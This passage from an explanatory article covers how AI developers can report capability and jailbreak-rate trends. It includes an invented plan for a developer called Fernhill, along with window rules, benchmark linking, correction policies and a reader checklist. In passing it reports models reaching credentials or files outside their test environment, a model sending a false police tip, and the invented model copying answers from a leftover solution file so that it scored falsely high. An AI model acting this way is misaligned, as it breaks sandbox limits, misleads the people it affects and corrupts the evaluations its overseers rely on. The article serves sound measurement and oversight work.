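There is also some evidence that attackers have become faster. Joos (2026) reports that the median time from disclosure to first confirmed exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. But the surge could produce part of this drop even if attackers were no faster, because when many more flaws are new, a larger share of the flaws that attackers exploit in any month will be new too.

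### Reporting by calendar or at each release

Anthropic uses both schedules. It publishes a system card with each model and regularly publishes a risk report that covers all its models. If a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last risk report, Anthropic must also publish an explanation of how the model changes the analysis. This fills most of the gap between risk reports, although Anthropic decides which models count as significantly more capable.

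Reporting at each release works well for test rates, because each new model has a new rate and customers need it before they switch. It works badly for incident counts. Anthropic released Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 at intervals of 24 and 39 days, so a count "since the last release" would cover a different amount of time, and probably of exposure, each time. Older models also continue to cause incidents. Haiku 4.5 was not a new model when it sent the false tip, so the card for the next release would not be an obvious place to record the incident. And if a company releases no models for six months, it would publish no incident counts during that time under this schedule.

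Calendar reports avoid these problems but need a clear data cut-off. The August 2026 risk report covers Anthropic's models and actions as of July 15. In late July, Anthropic found security incidents, including some from April that fall inside the window by date of occurrence but outside it by date of discovery. Anthropic sensibly took the incidents into account in the August report, but a rule for a trend has to specify which date counts. Otherwise, a company could decide report by report whether to include late discoveries or leave them for the next one.

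The law also uses both schedules. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, as enacted in 2025, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI submit a report on a model when they put it on the market and generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

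Both sets of rules treat serious incidents separately. In California, a company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the EU code, a company must report within 2 to 15 days of learning that its model was involved, depending on the type of harm. The false police tip was probably too minor to count under either. After Anthropic disclosed it, the Trump administration said AI companies must notify the parties affected by such incidents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

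A 15-day deadline that starts at discovery would have made little difference to the false tip, because Anthropic took 72 days to find it and then told the police nine days later. Anthropic now plans to publish findings about its models' behaviour regularly, with criteria for what it reports and when. To limit delays in discovery, such a schedule would also have to state how often the company searches its records.

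## A reporting plan carried through one year

A complete reporting plan fits on one page. The example below is for Fernhill, an invented AI developer whose models, dates and scores are also invented. Fernhill reports a capability index and a *jailbreak rate*, the share of attacks that get a model to help with something it should refuse. It publishes the plan on December 15, 2026, before the four reports the plan covers.

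| Field | Capability index | Jailbreak rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric and version | Index version 1. If the version changes, at least five models take both. | Share of 2,000 scenarios in which automated attacker version 1 succeeds, with one attempt each | A new test can't pass for a change in the models. |
| Population of models | Every numbered flagship model, launched or not, at its highest effort setting | The same models, with the safeguards customers would get | Counting only record-setters would favour lucky scores. |
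| Dating rule | First day of use by staff | Same | Delaying a launch can't flatten the trend. |
| Primary window | Latest 24 months | Newest model against the reference model | Eight quarterly models limit the effect of any one score, and a fixed reference exposes slow drift. |
| Baseline window | January 2023 to December 2024 | The November 2026 model, which is the reference | A baseline that stays put can't absorb a change of pace. |
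| Secondary windows | Latest 12 months; everything since January 2023 | Previous model; model from a year earlier | Short comparisons react sooner, and long ones are steadier. |
| Estimator and interval | Least-squares slope, with a 95% interval based on the scatter in the baseline window | Rate, with a 95% interval | One extraordinary model can't widen the interval that should expose it. |
| Data cut-off | Last day of each quarter | Same | Nobody can hold a report open for a better score. |
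| Publication dates | 20th of the next month | Same, and at every launch | Twenty days leave time for testing and checks. |
| Threshold for action | Primary slope ratio of 1.5: an outside evaluator investigates, and Fernhill gives its models no new permissions meanwhile | Upper end of interval above 5%: no launch | Estimates arrive late, so action starts before the pace has doubled, and a small test can't clear a model. |
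| Who may amend | Head of safety, with the evaluator's signature | Same | The launch team gains most from a good result, so it has no vote. |

Twenty days is realistic because METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. For the index, Fernhill also follows Epoch AI's *Methodology* in counting a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%.

Fernhill keeps old scores as first published unless it declares a correction. Anthropic refits its whole index for every report, which slightly shifts older scores. Fernhill's method is more useful for a trend that can trigger action, because readers know that a change in slope comes from new models rather than revisions to old scores.

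The fixed reference for the jailbreak rate matters because safety rates can differ widely between recent models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of more than 1,800 scenarios in which models used credentials or files from outside their test environment. The rate was 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2's rate was therefore 92% lower than Mythos 5's, 85% lower than Mythos 5.1's and 6% lower than Opus 5.5's, and the 6% difference is well within sampling error.

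Fernhill's index scores before the plan begins are as follows.

| Year | February | May | August | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 101 | 102 | 106 | 108 |
| 2024 | 112 | 116 | 119 | 120 |
| 2025 | 124 | 126 | 131 | 133 |
| 2026 | 136 | 141 | 141 | 144 |

The baseline slope is 12 points a year, and scores in the baseline window typically lie about 1 point from the line.

### A calendar date or a model release

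All of Fernhill's windows start on calendar dates. Fernhill could instead have started the recent line at an important model release, such as the May 2026 model, which scored 5 points higher than its predecessor. If the February 2027 model scores 148, a line starting at the May 2026 release rises by 9.6 points a year, or 0.80 times the baseline slope. The ratio is 0.90 for a line starting on January 1, 2026, and 1.17 for one starting at the August 2026 release.

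A calendar date such as January 1 is useful because nobody picks it in response to a surprisingly good result, though it is no more accurate in itself than a release date. Releases attract attention when models do surprisingly well, and developers control the release dates.

A release can mark a real change in how a company builds models, but even an obvious candidate for a breakpoint may not match the bend in the data. The breakpoint that Ho and colleagues found in April 2024 came several months before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that developers changed several things within a few months of those models' release, including training methods and the computing power models use to answer. Fernhill therefore allows a breakpoint at a release only if it names the release before that model has any scores.

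### April: an ordinary report

The February 2027 model scores 148. Fernhill publishes this table on April 20.

| Window | Models | Points per year (95% interval) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 24 months (primary) | 8 | 11.8 (10.3 to 13.3) | 0.98 (0.81 to 1.16) |
| Latest 12 months | 4 | 9.6 (5.2 to 14.0) | 0.80 |
| Since January 2023 | 17 | 12.0 (11.5 to 12.5) | 1.00 |

The report concludes that the pace has not detectably changed. An author free to choose the window could have reported a 20% slowdown from the latest four models or a 17% acceleration from the latest three. The table includes the 12-month row, but the baseline slope is well inside its interval, and the two longer windows show no slowdown.

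### July: a revised benchmark

In May, Fernhill replaces several benchmarks that have become too easy. Before testing its new model, it runs six older models on both versions of the index.

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 119 | 114 | −5 |
| May 2025 | 126 | 123 | −3 |
| November 2025 | 133 | 129 | −4 |
| May 2026 | 141 | 137 | −4 |
| November 2026 | 144 | 139 | −5 |
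| February 2027 | 148 | 145 | −3 |

The average shift is −4.0 points, with a 95% interval of ±0.9, and it shows no clear relation to a model's score. The May 2027 model scores 147 on version 2, so its linked score is 151.

| Window | Models | Points per year (95% interval) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 24 months (primary) | 8 | 11.4 (9.8 to 12.9) | 0.95 (0.77 to 1.12) |
| Latest 12 months | 4 | 13.6 (9.1 to 18.1) | 1.13 |
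| Since January 2023 | 18 | 12.0 (11.5 to 12.4) | 1.00 |

Without linking the two versions, the newest score would have dropped from 148 to 147, and the 12-month ratio would have been 0.73. An author who wanted a faster trend could have linked them through the November 2026 model alone, which gives a 12-month ratio of 1.23. Linking through the February 2027 model alone gives 1.03. The plan removes this choice by averaging over every model tested on both versions.

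### October: a model far above the line

The August model has a linked score of 160, six points above the long-run trend. A gap of this size is realistic. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend line, according to a statement reproduced in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

| Window | Models | Points per year (95% interval) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
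| Latest 24 months (primary) | 8 | 13.7 (12.1 to 15.3) | 1.14 (0.95 to 1.34) |
| Latest 12 months | 4 | 20.4 (15.8 to 25.0) | 1.70 |
| Since January 2023 | 19 | 12.4 (11.9 to 12.8) | 1.03 |

If authors could choose the window freely, one could have used the latest three models, whose slope is 24 points a year, and reported that progress had doubled. Another could have used the whole record and reported a 3% change. The primary ratio is well below the threshold of 1.5, but Fernhill can't safely ignore the new model, because a change that has only just begun has little effect on an estimate from eight models.

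The plan therefore has a separate early-warning rule:

1. When a new model has a score, Fernhill fits a line to the previous eight and forecasts the new one. If the score is more than three standard errors above the forecast, Fernhill raises a flag.
2. Within 30 days, Fernhill reruns the model, checks the grading of its answers and compares it with older models on an outside index. It also informs the evaluator.
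3. The flag stays up until the next model has a score, even if a correction lowers the first one. If the next model is also more than three standard errors above the same line, Fernhill acts as if the primary ratio had reached 1.5. Otherwise it takes the flag down.

The forecast for August was 153.4, with a standard error of about 1.3, so the score of 160 raises a flag.

If nothing has changed, this rule gives a false alarm in roughly 5% of years. A limit of two standard errors would give one in about 17%. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019), a guide for health service analysts, recommends three-sigma limits because two-sigma limits lead staff to waste time on false alerts.

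A flag is only a reason to investigate. The search that produced many false accelerations for Ho and colleagues also detected a simulated doubling of pace within two to three months, so a flag can be quick and useful even if it is unreliable.

### November: a grading error

During the 30-day check, Fernhill finds that the August model had copied some answers from a solution file left in the test environment, and the grader had marked them correct. No earlier model had found the file. Without those answers, the score drops from 160 to 157.

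Errors that mainly affect the newest models distort the trend's slope as well as its level. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a penalty term that made METR's success curves slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

British government statisticians already have rules for correcting errors. When the UK's science ministry, DSIT, finds an error but has no corrected figures yet, its May 2026 policy is to add a note that the numbers may change. It then marks revised columns with an [r] and explains the revision. The culture ministry, DCMS, reissues statistics with substantial errors as soon as possible and corrects minor ones within 12 months, under its *Revisions and Corrections Policy* (2026).

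Anyone applying such a policy must decide which revisions are substantial. In another department's *Statement on revision policy*, a revision is substantial if it "changes the story or overall trend". Fernhill had decided in advance to reissue a report if any of the three ratios changes by 0.1 or more. This correction changes the 12-month ratio by 0.30, so Fernhill reissues the October table.

| Window | Points per year, October | Points per year, corrected [r] | Slope ratio, October | Slope ratio, corrected [r] |
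|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 24 months (primary) | 13.7 | 12.7 (11.1 to 14.3) | 1.14 | 1.06 (0.87 to 1.25) |
| Latest 12 months | 20.4 | 16.8 (12.2 to 21.4) | 1.70 | 1.40 |
| Since January 2023 | 12.4 | 12.2 (11.8 to 12.6) | 1.03 | 1.01 |

The corrected score is 3.6 points above the forecast, just under the 3.8 needed to raise a flag. Even so, the early-warning rule keeps the flag in place until the November model has a score. If Fernhill could choose what to report, it might announce that the acceleration had been a grading mistake.

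### The jailbreak rate over the same year

The differences in this table are in percentage points.

| Model | Rate (95% interval) | Against reference (3.0%) | Against previous model | Against a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 2.8% (2.1 to 3.5) | −0.2 | −0.2 | −2.3 |
| May | 3.1% (2.3 to 3.9) | +0.1 | +0.3 | −1.3 |
| August | 4.6% (3.7 to 5.5) | +1.6 | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| November | 2.9% (2.2 to 3.6) | −0.1 | −1.7 | −0.1 |

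The August model's rate is below 5%, but its interval isn't entirely below 5%, so Fernhill uses the model only internally. In January, an author free to choose the comparison could have announced that the November model's jailbreak rate was 37% lower than the August model's. Most of that fall reverses the rise in August, so the November model's rate is only 0.1 percentage points below the reference.

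### January: the primary window is late

The November model has a linked score of 163.

| Window | Models | Points per year (95% interval) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 24 months (primary) | 8 | 14.4 (12.8 to 16.1) | 1.20 (1.00 to 1.41) |
| Latest 12 months | 4 | 20.4 (15.9 to 24.9) | 1.70 |
| Since January 2023 | 20 | 12.5 (12.1 to 12.9) | 1.04 |

In this invented example, Fernhill's true pace doubled after the May model, from 3 points a quarter to 6. The primary ratio is only 1.20 because six of the eight models in the window came before the change. If the faster pace continues without noise, the ratio will be 1.38 in April 2028 and 1.64 in July. The main rule would therefore trigger action about a year after the change.

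Anthropic had the same problem in 2026. In September, it judged that Mythos Preview had caused a one-time jump in its trend without speeding up later progress. By November, it thought a change of slope fitted better, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. The new estimate was 1.88 times the earlier pace, with an interval of 1.62 to 2.28. Mowshowitz also quotes Anthropic's S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, in which Anthropic acknowledges that it has failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. Anthropic's threshold covers acceleration that it observes or expects, and it declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models.

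Fernhill's November score is 6.7 points above the forecast from the line used in August, which exceeds the early-warning rule's limit of 4.1. Fernhill therefore brings in the evaluator and stops giving its models new permissions in January, six months before the primary ratio would have required it.

Two high scores are still too few to show whether the pace has changed or the scores jumped once. Fernhill could now move the start of its primary window to July 2027, but the new slope would depend entirely on these two scores. If nobody had found the grading error, they would have been 160 and 163, and the ratio from July would have been exactly 1.0.

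NHS England and NHS Improvement suggest three questions to ask before recalculating the limits on a chart. Is the change statistically significant? Can anyone identify a real change in the process that caused it? Has it lasted for enough data points? In their dice-roll example, an analyst recalculates the limits after only four new points, and the chart then flags three later weeks as unusual although the dice haven't changed. But if an analyst never recalculates, the old limits can hide later changes.

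For Fernhill, the answer to the first question is yes. The second is also a yes, because the company changed its training method in July. The third is a no. The head of safety and the evaluator therefore sign an amendment on January 20, 2028 that adds to the plan without replacing the primary window:

- From April, the table has an extra row for models since July 1, 2027.
- That row can replace the primary window once it contains six models. For the four reports after that, Fernhill will publish both.
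- If the scores jumped once and then returned to the old pace, the February 2028 model should score about 164.5. If the pace has doubled, it should score about 169.
- Fernhill had seen the August and November scores when it wrote the amendment, but the February model had none.

The two forecasts are the most useful part because they differ by 4.5 points, several times the usual scatter, so the next model should give strong evidence within weeks. The original plan stays online next to the amendment, so anyone can check that Fernhill made the forecasts first.

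### Judging someone else's trend

These questions apply to any published claim that AI progress, or a safety measure, has sped up or slowed down. The first three usually take only a few minutes to answer.

1. What are the first and last dates, and did the author fix them before seeing the newest score? If not, look for the same calculation with neighbouring start dates.
2. How many models does the recent window contain? With two or three, treat the slope as a reason to wait for the next model.
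3. What happens without the last model, or the last two?
4. What is the comparison? For a safety rate, compare the newest model with its predecessor, an older model and a fixed limit.
5. Which models did the author leave out, and would the rule for including them have been the same if they had scored differently?
6. Did the models at both ends take the same version of the test? If not, ask how many took both.
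7. Does the newest score depend on a few tasks? METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7 when it excluded tasks that were publicly available, mainly because the model did very well on five of them.
8. Does a second index agree? *Frontier Lag* repeated its analysis with a different capability index, and two of its main results kept their direction, although that index covered only 55% of the papers.
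9. What does the interval leave out? It rarely includes the choice of window, and it may not include errors in linking two versions of a test.
10. Is there a dated record of corrections and changes to the method? A record with several entries is a better sign than none, since long-running series usually need some.
11. What result would have led the author to the opposite conclusion? If the author never committed to one, even a correct slope is weak support for the claim.
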